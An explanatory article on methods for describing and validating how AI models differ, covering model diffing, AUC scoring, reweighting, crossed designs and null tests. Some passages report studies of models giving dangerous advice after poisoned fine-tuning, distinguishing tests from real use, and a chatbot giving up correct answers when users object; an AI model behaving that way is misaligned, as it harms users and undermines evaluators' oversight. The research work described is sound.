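*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used matched prompts in this way. It also scored answers from Llama 3 and two rival models on a fixed list of ten common differences, such as formality. Predictions of which model wrote an answer, based on these scores, were right 75% of the time on writing and chat prompts, but only 66% of the time on science, maths and coding prompts (guessing would give 50%). Matching the prompts makes the comparison fair, but the size of the difference still depends on which prompts the tester chose.

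Matching is harder with records of AI agents that worked on different tasks. *Hodoscope* (2026) instead summarises each action without its task-specific details before comparing groups of agents, which should remove at least some of the effect of topic.

### From twenty pairs to a tested description

Pope and colleagues first group a large set of prompts, the prompt bank, by meaning, and call each group a context. Both models answer the prompts with the same settings.

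For each context, GPT-5 typically reads 20 answers from each of the two models being compared and describes how they differ in at most about 100 words, focusing on content over style. Qwen3-Next then tests the description on answers to other prompts from the same context. It is given the description and one answer at a time, but isn't told which model wrote the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the first of the two models.

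The researchers summarise these ratings with the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a random answer from the first model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the second, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that the ratings separate the two models no better than chance, and 1 means that they separate them perfectly.

A useless description can score above 0.5 by luck. If a tester checked 135 useless descriptions and accepted any whose score had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about seven would pass. Pope and colleagues therefore limit the *false discovery rate* to 5%. This rate is the expected share of accepted descriptions that are no better than chance.

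They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method that ranks the descriptions by how unlikely their scores would be by chance. With 135 descriptions, the threshold for the top-ranked one is a probability of 0.05/135, or about 0.04%. The threshold rises with each rank and reaches 1.5% for the 41st. The procedure accepts every description down to the last one that meets its threshold.

This guards against luck in the held-out answers, but not against a skew shared by the examples used to write the description and those used to score it, as in the lizard case.

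### Recovering a planted difference

Pope and colleagues tested the method on known differences by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model playing one of 36 personas, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone who wants to acquire wealth. The prompts asked whether the model would say a given statement, and each context contained statements about one persona. For each persona the model played, the researchers looked at the 35 contexts about the other personas and repeated the test four times.

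On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged that 65% of the contexts produced a description matching the planted persona. The 65% is approximate, because Gemini agreed with one human rater 83% of the time and with another 77% of the time, and the two raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

| Descriptions | AUC in the context they came from | AUC in other contexts |
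|---|---|---|
| All that passed | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Judged to match the persona | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Judged to miss the persona | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The match rate varied widely between personas. Descriptions matched in 88% of contexts for a persona that wanted to influence the world, but in 48% for an atheist persona. Atheism was easy to find only with prompts that raised related subjects. The rate was 10% for a persona opposed to LGBTQ rights, probably because Gemini was reluctant to play it.

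The descriptions that missed the persona still had an AUC of 0.90. Pope and colleagues found that these usually captured related but less specific traits. The AUC may also have been high because every persona came with the same instruction to speak as if the opinions were the model's own. In the paper's worked example, the unmodified model instead replies that, as an AI, it has no personal opinions. A description such as "Model 1 speaks as a neutral AI and Model 2 gives personal opinions" could therefore separate the two models whichever persona the researchers had planted. Comparing two personas with each other would remove this clue.

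Passing the test shows that a description helps another model tell the answers apart, but not that it identifies what changed. A long description can pass because one part is useful, even if another part is wrong. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that a validated description may be inaccurate in places and may not explain why the models differ.

### How far do descriptions of real changes carry over?

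Pope and colleagues then compared three pairs of models. The first was Llama 3.1 8B and a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The second was Llama 3 8B before and after the researchers edited ten facts into its weights. The third was Llama 2 7B and a version trained to forget Harry Potter.

They used three prompt banks: the persona statements, now in 135 categories; BOLD, in which models finish sentences from Wikipedia; and TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. The table gives averages over three runs. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the last column shows how much of the advantage over chance disappeared in other contexts.

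| Change to the model | Prompt bank | Descriptions that passed | AUC, same context | AUC, other contexts | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Persona | 108 of 135 | 0.740 | 0.686 | 23% |
| | BOLD | 25 of 50 | 0.703 | 0.636 | 33% |
| | TruthfulQA | 13 of 15 | 0.707 | 0.661 | 22% |
| Edited facts | Persona | 41 of 135 | 0.626 | 0.571 | 44% |
| | BOLD | 37 of 50 | 0.709 | 0.608 | 48% |
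| | TruthfulQA | 13 of 15 | 0.705 | 0.681 | 12% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | Persona | 0 of 135 | – | – | – |
| | BOLD | 10 of 50 | 0.588 | 0.551 | 42% |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.7 of 15 | 0.578 | 0.536 | 54% |

The paper describes the scores in other contexts as only moderately lower, which is fair for the reasoning training. But some descriptions of the other two changes lost about half their advantage. For the planted personas, the loss was 14%.

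Part of the drop may come from selection. A description passes because of its score in its own context, so the table is more likely to include descriptions whose scores there were high by chance. With 400 ratings per description, the number used for the Harry Potter comparison, chance typically moves an AUC near 0.5 by about 0.03, compared with the drop of 0.037 on BOLD.

Individual descriptions also varied widely around these averages. After the researchers edited the ten facts, Llama often presented entertainers as political figures with links to the Soviet Union or Albania. One of the edits had inserted Tirana, the Albanian capital. The description of this change had an AUC of 0.877 in its own context, where the prompts were mostly about entertainers, but only 0.555 in others. By contrast, one description of the reasoning training, which mentions step-by-step analysis and explicit ethical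 limits, had an AUC of 0.919 in its own context and 0.952 in others.

"Other contexts" here means other groups of prompts from the same bank. All the persona prompts ask whether the model would say a certain statement, so a high score across them doesn't show that a description would hold when a user asks for help with a spreadsheet. The Harry Potter results depended on the bank. The persona prompts revealed no side effects, but on the BOLD prompts the altered model more often left sentences unfinished or gave vague or incorrect facts.

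Pope and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the method may miss rare failures because it examines typical answers. Their comparison is indirect evidence about frequency because it changes the kind of prompt, not how often each kind appears.

### How often, and how reliably?

An AUC doesn't show whether a difference is small but widespread or large but rare. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues measure the size and frequency of differences separately in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). They find differences using 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and score the descriptions on 500 others. A judge model compares the two models' answers to each prompt and selects the one that shows the described behaviour more strongly, or neither.

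- *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which the judge picks one of the two answers.
- *Accuracy* is the share of those picks that agree with the description about which model shows the behaviour more.

Earlier work used a single score, which amounts to the share of prompts where the description is right minus the share where it is wrong:

combined score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A difference that appears on 10% of prompts and always points to the right model scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A difference that appears on every prompt but points to the right model only 55% of the time also scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Someone deciding whether to release a model would probably want to treat the two differently.

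The problem also arises with real models. Kempf and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 7B with a version trained to give risky financial advice. The last column below shows the formula's result for three of their descriptions.

| Description of the altered model | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
| Often makes up facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
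| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |

Sorting by the combined score would put the harmful advice last. The 100% accuracy is uncertain because it is based on only 17 prompts (3.4% of 500). Even if the true accuracy were 84%, the description would be right all 17 times about 5% of the time.

How often a difference appears depends on the prompts as well as the models. The altered model was trained on financial advice, so a test with more questions about money would probably have given a higher figure. But the measured frequency can be quite accurate for a fixed set of prompts. When the researchers compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the judge found a difference in the use of tables on 11.4% of prompts. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

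### How an average hides a rare difference

Suppose a tester gives two versions of a chatbot the same 1,000 prompts, 20 of which ask about doses of medicine. The old version answers all of them safely, but the new one recommends a dangerous dose in 10 answers. A judge rates every answer for safety from 0 to 10, giving safe answers 9 on average and dangerous ones 1.

| | Old version | New version |
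|---|---|---|
| Average over all 1,000 answers | 9.00 | 8.92 |
| Average over the 20 answers about doses | 9.0 | 5.0 |

If ratings of safe answers typically vary by 1.5 points, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.08 between the overall averages. Chance is much less likely to explain the four-point drop on the dose questions. The writer of the description would probably miss the problem too, because a random sample of 20 pairs from the whole set would contain no dangerous answers 82% of the time. Putting the dose questions in their own context would make the change easy to find, but would leave only 20 prompts to split between writing the description and scoring it.

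An AUC hides rare differences in the same way. Suppose a share *s* of the new version's answers are unmistakable and the ratings of the rest are uninformative. The AUC is then 0.5 + *s*/2. If 3.4% of answers contain harmful advice, the AUC is 0.517. Descriptions of the Harry Potter change needed an AUC of about 0.57 to pass, and the new behaviour would have to appear in 14% of answers to reach that.

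Sometimes the prompts hardly bring out the difference. Kempf and colleagues also tested a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The assumption appeared when they asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but neither of the diffing methods they tried found it. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. Even on those 57, with 200 answers per prompt from each model, the altered model did not make the assumption significantly more often than the original. The same was true of 513 promising prompts from a larger collection, so a bigger sample from the same source was not enough.

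Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that a model can behave dangerously on some prompts but not on similar ones. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. They then asked it pairs of questions that differed mainly in theme. The paper calls behaviour such as giving dangerous advice "misaligned". None of the answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

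In another experiment, insecure code made up 20% of the training examples. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt also told the model to format its answer as Python code. If 1% of a test's prompts used that format, they would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. Dubiński and colleagues measured behaviour and did not ask another model to describe it, but a description based only on answers to standard questions would have had almost no misalignment to report.

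### Differences that carry over

Some differences between models hold across different sets of prompts. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of four models from different companies had written an answer. A classifier trained on answers to one set of prompts was right 88% to 99% of the time on three other sets, compared with 25% for guessing. Four sizes of the same Qwen model were harder to tell apart, with 60% accuracy even on the prompt set used for training.

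These classifiers didn't have to describe the difference in words. They did almost as well when the researchers shuffled the words in each answer, so they could rely heavily on word choice. The results show that a difference can hold on new prompts, but not that a written description of it would.

Testers who can see more than a model's answers may find changes that their prompts don't bring out. *Diff Mining* compares the probabilities that two models assign to possible next tokens, and reports that these can reveal the effects of further training even on text unrelated to that training. When Kempf and colleagues tried a related method on the two Gemini versions, though, it mostly found differences in formatting and minor wording. Testers can also compare the models' internal features, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that training can change how a network represents a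 feature it already had, and that current methods can mistake the changed feature for a new one.

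## How should the examples be chosen?

A description of how two models differ can be accurate for the prompts it was based on but nearly useless for others. Better examples would help, but no single set of examples suits every claim. The table gives three claims about a chatbot that sometimes abandons a correct answer when a user objects.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Examples it needs |
|---|---|---|
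| The chatbot gives in to about 3% of objections | Typical use | A sample of real conversations, or a sample weighted to match them |
| The chatbot gives in whenever the user claims to be an expert | The rule it follows | Conversations where this rule and its rivals predict different replies |
| Claiming to be an expert makes the chatbot more likely to give in | A cause | Conversations where the claim of expertise varies independently of everything else |

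Researchers can easily collect examples for one kind of claim and then make another. According to *PolMeth Europe*, a presentation on survey experiments, researchers often intend to describe preferences but report their results in causal language, or the reverse. Similarly, the even mix of ordinary and altered strings in ArticulateRules suits a claim about which rule a model follows, but not one about how often the model errs on everyday text.

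### Sampling typical use

The simplest way to support a claim about typical use is to draw inputs at random from deployment. However, a small random sample may include no rare kinds of input.

*Stratified sampling* avoids this. The tester divides the inputs into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number from each, much as quantile sampling does with weak and strong activations. The test then has the wrong proportions, which the tester can correct by giving each example a weight:

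*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is how often that kind of input occurs in the target distribution, usually deployment, and *q*(*x*) is how often it occurs in the test. Suppose a test has 50 ordinary and 50 discriminating examples, and a description is wrong on 2% of the ordinary examples and 60% of the discriminating ones. In deployment, 1% of inputs are discriminating.

| | Ordinary | Discriminating | Total |
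|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the test | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Errors | 1 | 30 | 31 |
| Share of deployment, *p* | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Share of the test, *q* | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Weight of each example, *p*/*q* | 1.98 | 0.02 | |
| Weighted errors | 1.98 | 0.60 | 2.58 |

The description is wrong on 31% of the test but would be wrong on only about 2.6% of inputs in deployment. The 2.6% figure is the right one for a claim about typical use. For a claim about the rule the AI follows, the most important figure is the description's 60% error rate on inputs where a rival description would give a different answer.

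### What reweighting costs

Weights make an estimate less precise when a few examples count for much more than the rest. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) gives a standard measure of the loss, the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, this is the number of examples. In the case above, it is 100² / (50 × 1.98² + 50 × 0.02²), or about 51. The test is roughly as informative about deployment as 51 equally weighted examples, because the discriminating half gets almost no weight. The estimate of 2.6% also depends heavily on one error among the ordinary examples. It would have been 0.6% with no such errors and 4.6% with two.

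Reweighting in the other direction can be much worse. If a test has 99 ordinary examples and one discriminating example, and the tester wants to know the error on an even mix, the one discriminating example gets half the weight, and the effective sample size is about 4.

A tester who only wanted to estimate the deployment error could choose a better split from the start. The standard rule samples each stratum in proportion to its share of deployment multiplied by how much the results within it vary, which here means about 97 ordinary examples and three discriminating ones. But three examples are far too few to test which rule the system follows, so measuring both requires a larger test or two separate ones.

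Another response is to make the weights less extreme. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes raising them to a power, which makes the results more stable but loses some of the correction. In our example, taking the square root of each weight raises the effective sample size from 51 to 60, but also raises the estimated error from 2.6% to 7.3%. The added stability isn't worth that change here, though it might be with more extreme weights.

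Dividing examples into strata can also save effort when people check an AI judge's scores. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews in strata where the judge predicts human ratings well. This saves the most effort when the judge's reliability differs a lot between strata and the stratum where it is most reliable is large.

### A case with very rare examples

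In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) used stratified sampling to test whether language models can spot money laundering. One of their datasets has about a million simulated transactions, of which only 1,251 (0.12%) are illicit. They kept every illicit transaction and 2,502 legitimate ones: all 363 that conventional classifiers scored as most suspicious, plus random draws from three other strata. Each transaction drawn from those three strata represents about 474 on average.

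A system that flagged every transaction would be right 33.3% of the time on the smaller set, but only 0.123% of the time on the full data. The seven language models did little better. Without weights, 31.6% to 34.1% of their flags were right, which a reader might mistake for modest skill. With weights, their flags were right 0.94 to 1.03 times as often as those of a system that flagged everything. The prompts didn't clearly mark which transaction to judge, so the models might do better with clearer ones. But the weights would have the same effect on a description that predicts which transactions a system will flag.

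The choice of strata also mattered. In tests with two conventional classifiers, Nitarach and colleagues compared their method with a weighted random sample of legitimate transactions of the same size. The typical error in the F1 score was at most 2.6 percentage points with their method and 4.4 to 7.4 points with the random sample. But the confidence intervals were 27 to 55 points wide on average, because one wrong flag on a heavily weighted transaction can count as hundreds of wrong flags.

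### Inputs the test never included

If the test has no examples of some kind of input, *q*(*x*) is zero and the weight is undefined. Reweighting the other examples can't help, because none of them shows what the system does on the missing kind. For example, if every test string has "lizard" first, the "starts with" rule gets a perfect score under any weighting.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes two assumptions when it weights scores to match deployment. The test distribution must be able to produce every kind of input that deployment contains, and the results for each kind must follow the same pattern in both. The second assumption can fail when the kinds are defined too broadly. If all the medical questions in a test are about colds but many users ask about cancer, giving the medical questions more weight assumes that the chatbot handles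 both subjects alike. The tester has to collect questions about cancer or leave cancer out of the claim.

### Crossing the factors

Weighting the examples can't separate the effects of two factors that always occur together, so claims about causes need a different design. In a *crossed design*, the tester combines every value of one factor with every value of another.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) re-examined evidence that language models internally distinguish tests from real use. Earlier researchers had trained probes to distinguish the two using a network's activity. But test prompts tend to look like exam questions and real prompts like chat, so the results would fit either a probe that detects evaluation or one that detects exam format.

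Devbunova therefore varied the purpose of a prompt separately from its format, which gave four groups instead of the usual two. The two added groups were opening lines of dialogues from a conversational benchmark and real user prompts that another model had rewritten as exam questions. Devbunova trained one probe for Llama 3.1 8B on the usual two groups and a second on all four. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

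| Purpose and format | Probe trained on the usual two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test, exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use, exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the format. Length is an unlikely explanation, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two groups of training examples. Rewriting casual prompts in a formal, academic tone also made almost no difference, but small artefacts did matter. At first, some of the rewritten prompts contained answers that the rewriting model had added by accident. Removing these raised the share classified as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%.

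The second probe's success is weaker evidence that it detects evaluation. It was trained on examples from all four groups, so it could have learned to recognise the particular datasets. It also failed to classify any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests. Crossing the two factors was therefore enough to reject the first description, but it did not establish that the second probe detects evaluation.

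### Crossing many factors at once

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues extended the same idea to about ten attributes. They built 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers by combining values for skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, education, name and other attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated from 0 to 10 how likely each freelancer was to be hired for each of 16 projects.

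Experience and daily rate may rise together in real profiles, like size and quiet in the flats, but they are uncorrelated in a fully crossed set. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that a simple regression then gives each attribute's average effect directly, but may not if the researcher excludes some combinations. Hoffmann and colleagues had to exclude some because a freelancer with no completed projects can't have client ratings. They combined projects, ratings and a platform badge into a single reputation attribute with five values, which could then vary independently of the other attributes.

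Too little experience lowered Gemini's rating of a freelancer by 2.25 points, having no reputation on the platform by 1.2, and very different skills by 0.7. Names that suggested a woman or an Arab man changed the rating by no more than 0.002 points on average. These figures depend on the values used in the test, as with the sizes and noise levels of flats, and on the task. When Gemini ranked three freelancers instead of rating one, skills became the most important attribute and names mattered more. "Gemini hardly considers names" would therefore be a poor description of how it ranks candidates.

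### The cost of unusual combinations

A crossed design gives every combination of attributes equal weight, including ones that rarely occur. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that their profiles don't represent real freelancers, because they wanted to isolate the effect of each attribute. But equal weighting can distort an attribute's average effect when that effect depends on another attribute.

*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) shows how large the distortion can be. It reanalysed an experiment in which 1,583 American voters chose between invented political candidates. Each attribute varied independently, with every value equally likely, so two thirds of the invented Republicans supported abortion rights or were neutral, compared with three of 296 real Republican legislators.

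With these invented profiles, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's support by only 0.09 percentage points. The researchers then fitted a model to the voters' choices and used it to simulate the experiment with realistic profiles. Being a woman raised support by 5.69 points when the other attributes matched those of real Democrats and lowered it by 1.98 points when they matched those of real Republicans. For presidential candidates, the choice of profiles made little difference because the effect of gender hardly depended on the other attributes.

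de la Cuesta and colleagues suggest a compromise when only one or two factors are of interest. The researcher varies those factors evenly and draws everything else from the real distribution. A chatbot tester could take real conversations, for instance, and randomly add or remove the user's claim to be an expert. This would show the effect of the claim in typical conversations without creating many strange ones.

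If there is no real distribution to copy, as with a product nobody has used yet, the tester can compare results under several plausible distributions. For another voting study, de la Cuesta and colleagues considered one setting where voters see each fact about a candidate 20% of the time and another where they see it 80% of the time.

### Choosing the next example by disagreement

A tester who wants to know which of several descriptions is right can search for discriminating examples directly. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, developed this approach to find out which image-recognition networks see digits as people do. The networks agreed on most ordinary images, so those images could hardly distinguish them. The researchers instead generated images that one network confidently read as a 7 and another as a 3. Their basic score for an image *x* is:

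score(*x*) = min{P_A(7 | *x*), P_B(3 | *x*)}

The first term is network A's probability that the image shows a 7, and the second is network B's probability that it shows a 3. The score is the smaller of the two, so it is high only if both probabilities are high. At least one network must be wrong about a high-scoring image, whatever a person sees in it.

A later study, *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), compared this approach with two others. Six networks predicted people's ratings of how different two faces looked. One network did significantly better than all the others on pairs chosen because the networks' predictions disagreed, but none did on random pairs or on pairs that covered the range of faces systematically.

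The same approach works for written descriptions. The tester works out what each candidate predicts for many possible inputs, runs the system on an input where the predictions differ, and drops the candidates that were wrong. If each test removes half of the remaining candidates, ten tests can reduce 1,000 to one. Random sampling takes about 200 examples to rule out 1,000 wrong candidates, by the earlier formula, if each is wrong on 5% of inputs. However, an input that splits the candidates evenly may be hard to find.

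The tester should write down the predictions first, because a vague description is easy to reinterpret once the tester knows the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses a similar standard to grade AI agents that plan experiments. An agent that proposes an experiment gets no credit for predictive reasoning unless it predicts concretely how the different candidate mechanisms would respond.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces an agent that tests competing descriptions of a feature. For each description, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that should not. One feature's first description was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. The revised descriptions added that the text was in informal French, so an English request for technical help, which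 fits only the original, would distinguish them from it.

A revised description ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the process, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Revisions had an advantage, because each original competed with up to four of them. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The agent also writes separate prompts for each description. Scoring all of a feature's descriptions on the combined set of prompts would be fairer.

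Choosing only examples on which the candidate descriptions disagree can miss errors they share. If the lizard classifier also accepts "iguana", for example, neither the "contains" rule nor the "starts with" rule predicts it. The test should therefore include some inputs on which the candidates agree. The error rate on examples chosen by disagreement also can't be converted into an error rate for deployment. Nitarach and colleagues could calculate weights because they knew each transaction's chance of selection, but an input that someone searched for has no such probability.

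### Changing only the base rate

To find out whether frequency itself affects a description, the tester has to vary only the base rate, as in the prompts proposed for the lizard classifier. This is harder with natural text, where adding examples of a class can also change the topics and wording.

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) shows how to vary the frequency of a sentence pattern while keeping the verbs the same, although it did this in training data rather than in test examples. The study used ten verbs that can take two patterns, as in "give the book to her" and "give her the book". The researchers tripled the frequency of the more conventional pattern, made the two patterns equally common, or tripled the less conventional one, then measured how much GPT-2's tendency to avoid the less conventional pattern changed. The changes were +0.73, −0.43 and −0.29 respectively,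 compared with +0.03 in a control condition. Because the verbs stayed the same, differences between them can't explain these results.

A similar test of descriptions could use pairs of replies. For each of 100 questions, the tester collects one reply in which the chatbot gives in and one in which it holds firm. In both conditions, the writer of the description sees one reply to each question, but the chatbot gives in on 50 questions in one condition and on five in the other. The tester then repeats this, changing which questions get which kind of reply, so that giving in isn't linked to a particular topic.

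A statement of how often the chatbot gives in should change between conditions, but not a statement of when it gives in. The tester would score both on the same fixed set of conversations. This design restricts the questions to those on which the chatbot only sometimes gives in. The tester could avoid that restriction by editing the replies, but the edits could introduce artefacts.

### What to report about the examples

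Researchers often leave out the information that readers need to judge a set of examples. De la Cuesta and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of the political science studies they reviewed included a theoretical reason for their mix of profiles. Hoffmann and colleagues give a detailed account, but the attribute values they list would produce 21,600 profiles, twice as many as they tested, and they don't explain the difference.

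Publishing the examples with their weights lets other people reuse them, as Nitarach and colleagues did. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that if the definition of a harmful output changes, researchers can apply the new one to the same weighted samples without generating more text.

A report on a description of AI behaviour should state:

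- whether the description is a claim about typical use, a rule or a cause;
- where the discovery and scoring examples came from, how the tester chose them, and what the writer knew about that choice;
- how many examples of each kind each set contains, and which kinds are missing;
- the error for each kind separately, so that readers can apply their own proportions;
- the target distribution, the weights and the effective sample size, if the tester reweighted the results;
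- which rival descriptions the tester considered, and which examples could have told them apart.

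## How can a spurious description be detected?

Choosing examples carefully makes a spurious description less likely, but people often have to judge a description after someone else has chosen the examples. They can still test it in four ways: run the same procedure where there is nothing to find, change the examples around the question, check whether the description helps people predict behaviour on edited inputs, and edit the supposed cause of the behaviour. These tests catch different errors, so a description can pass three and fail the fourth.

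### Running the procedure where there is nothing to find

Some procedures produce a description even when there is no pattern to describe. To check for this, a tester could shuffle the "accept" and "reject" labels among the lizard classifier's strings, so that no rule connects the strings to their labels, and ask for the rule again. For a description of how two models differ, the tester could compare a model with itself. If the new descriptions score about as well as the original, the original score is not evidence of a real pattern.

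Repeating the shuffle gives a probability. Suppose the tester shuffles the labels *m* times, and in *b* of those runs the new description scores at least as well as the original. The chance of such a good score without any real pattern is then roughly

(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

If none of 19 shuffles produces a score as good as the original, the p-value is 1/20, or 5%. The random directions in BERT served as a similar comparison, and they seemed as meaningful as real neurons.

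Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested an AI auditor on models with and without planted flaws. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict patients' condition six months later, then made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had an implausible jump in risk, for example at a certain age. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. It could only submit data for invented patients and read the predictions.

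The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, although the prompt allowed an empty list. It listed an average of 17.3 problems per run for clean models and 10.0 for flawed ones, so a long list did not indicate a planted flaw. The order of the list was more informative, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. However, clean models' lists also had a first item, which passed a check against the model in only six runs.

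A model with no planted flaw can still have real oddities. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% fell short of the standard they had set in advance. Most of these were real but small, such as slight steps in models whose predictions move in steps by design. The researchers could not find 15% of the checkable problems in the models at all.

The auditor also had to list every relationship in the model that a doctor would not expect. In runs on clean models, it listed a median of 58 of these hypotheses. The auditor was following instructions, so these don't count as false alarms, but they show how easily such a request produces hypotheses. After merging repeats, Liu and Yang tested 601 hypotheses on patients who joined the trial later.

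| Source of the relationships | Number tested | Held in later patients |
|---|---|---|
| AI auditor | 601 | 11% |
| Random pairs of inputs | 348 | 6% |
| Conventional statistical scan | 101 | 28% |

The scan had an advantage because it listed only its strongest candidates. Among relationships that also held in the training data, the auditor's success rate was 33% and the scan's was 30%. Many of the auditor's failed hypotheses may have described the models accurately. The auditor's formulas closely reproduced the models' predictions, but the models had probably learned some noise along with the real patterns. A stricter test would train the models on shuffled outcomes, so that any relationship they learned would be due to chance.

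If a procedure fails this kind of test, its output needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it. Passing shows only that the procedure can distinguish a pattern from no pattern, and it may still describe the wrong pattern. In Set A of the lizard example, the "starts with" rule agrees with all the real labels but only about half of the shuffled ones, so it passes easily. A procedure that never reports anything would also pass, so the tester also needs planted flaws. A procedure that finds those may still miss other flaws. The flaws Liu and Yang planted were mostly large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for.

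### Changing the surrounding examples

A self-report should not depend on irrelevant examples in the prompt. A tester can check this by changing the examples while keeping the model and the question the same. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop paper by Konrad, does this with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Konrad first pushed each model's internal activity towards joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded its answers to questions about how it felt. Konrad then asked the model, without pushing it, to predict how it would answer if pushed towards a named emotion, such as joy. In some conditions, the prompt began with four answers the model had given when pushed towards a different emotion, such as anger. The prompt labelled these as the model's previous answers but did not name the emotion.

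The main measure, *source pull*, compares the words in the prediction with the words in two real answers:

source pull = overlap with the answer given under the wrong emotion − overlap with the answer given under the named emotion

A positive score means the prediction is closer to the wrong answer. A perfect prediction would have scored between −0.75 and −0.96 on average, depending on the model.

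| Before the question | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four examples with the answers removed | −0.014 | +0.002 | −0.042 |
| Four answers given under a different emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |

The misleading answers moved all three models' predictions towards the wrong emotion. In Llama's most extreme case, it had to predict its answer under joy after seeing answers given under fear. It predicted a mix of anxiety and excitement, almost exactly its answer under fear.

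Source pull was also higher with eight misleading examples than with one. It rose from close to zero to 0.11 for Qwen and Gemma, and from 0.14 to 0.18 for Llama. This is only indirect evidence about the evaluation distribution, because Konrad changed the number of misleading examples in the prompt, not their share among other examples.

The effect largely disappeared when the prompt named the emotion behind the examples and told the model to ignore them. When the prompt instead attributed the examples to the emotion in question, source pull was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.04 for Llama, but about zero for Qwen.

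Failing this test shows that the self-report depends on the examples in the prompt, but not that the model has no self-knowledge. The prompt presented the misleading answers as the model's own, so it was reasonable to use them as a guide. Also, the predictions made without any examples were barely closer to the right answer than to the wrong one, so there was little accurate self-report for the examples to disturb.

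Konrad counts a condition as a pass if the 95% confidence interval for source pull includes zero. A prediction that has nothing in common with either answer would score exactly zero, so a model could pass by always giving the same irrelevant reply. The tester therefore needs to check accuracy as well as stability.

Random variation between replies can also look like an effect of the examples. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's explanations can differ between runs even when the input is the same. The tester should therefore ask the question many times with each set of examples.

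### Predicting what happens after an edit

If a description is right, it should help people predict what the system does on inputs they haven't seen. Chen and colleagues measure this with explanations that models give for their own answers. They have language models write new questions that seem relevant to an explanation, and people judge which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each one. Precision, as before, is the share of these implied answers that the model actually gives. A second score, generality, measures how varied the questions with an implied answer are:

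generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

GPT-4, for example, said a BLT sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. This implies that pork belly would be hard to find too, but GPT-4 said it wouldn't be. Average precision on such yes-or-no questions was about 80%. How plausible people found an explanation was almost unrelated to its precision.

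To check the method, Chen and colleagues made a model explain an answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the score can detect an explanation that is clearly wrong.

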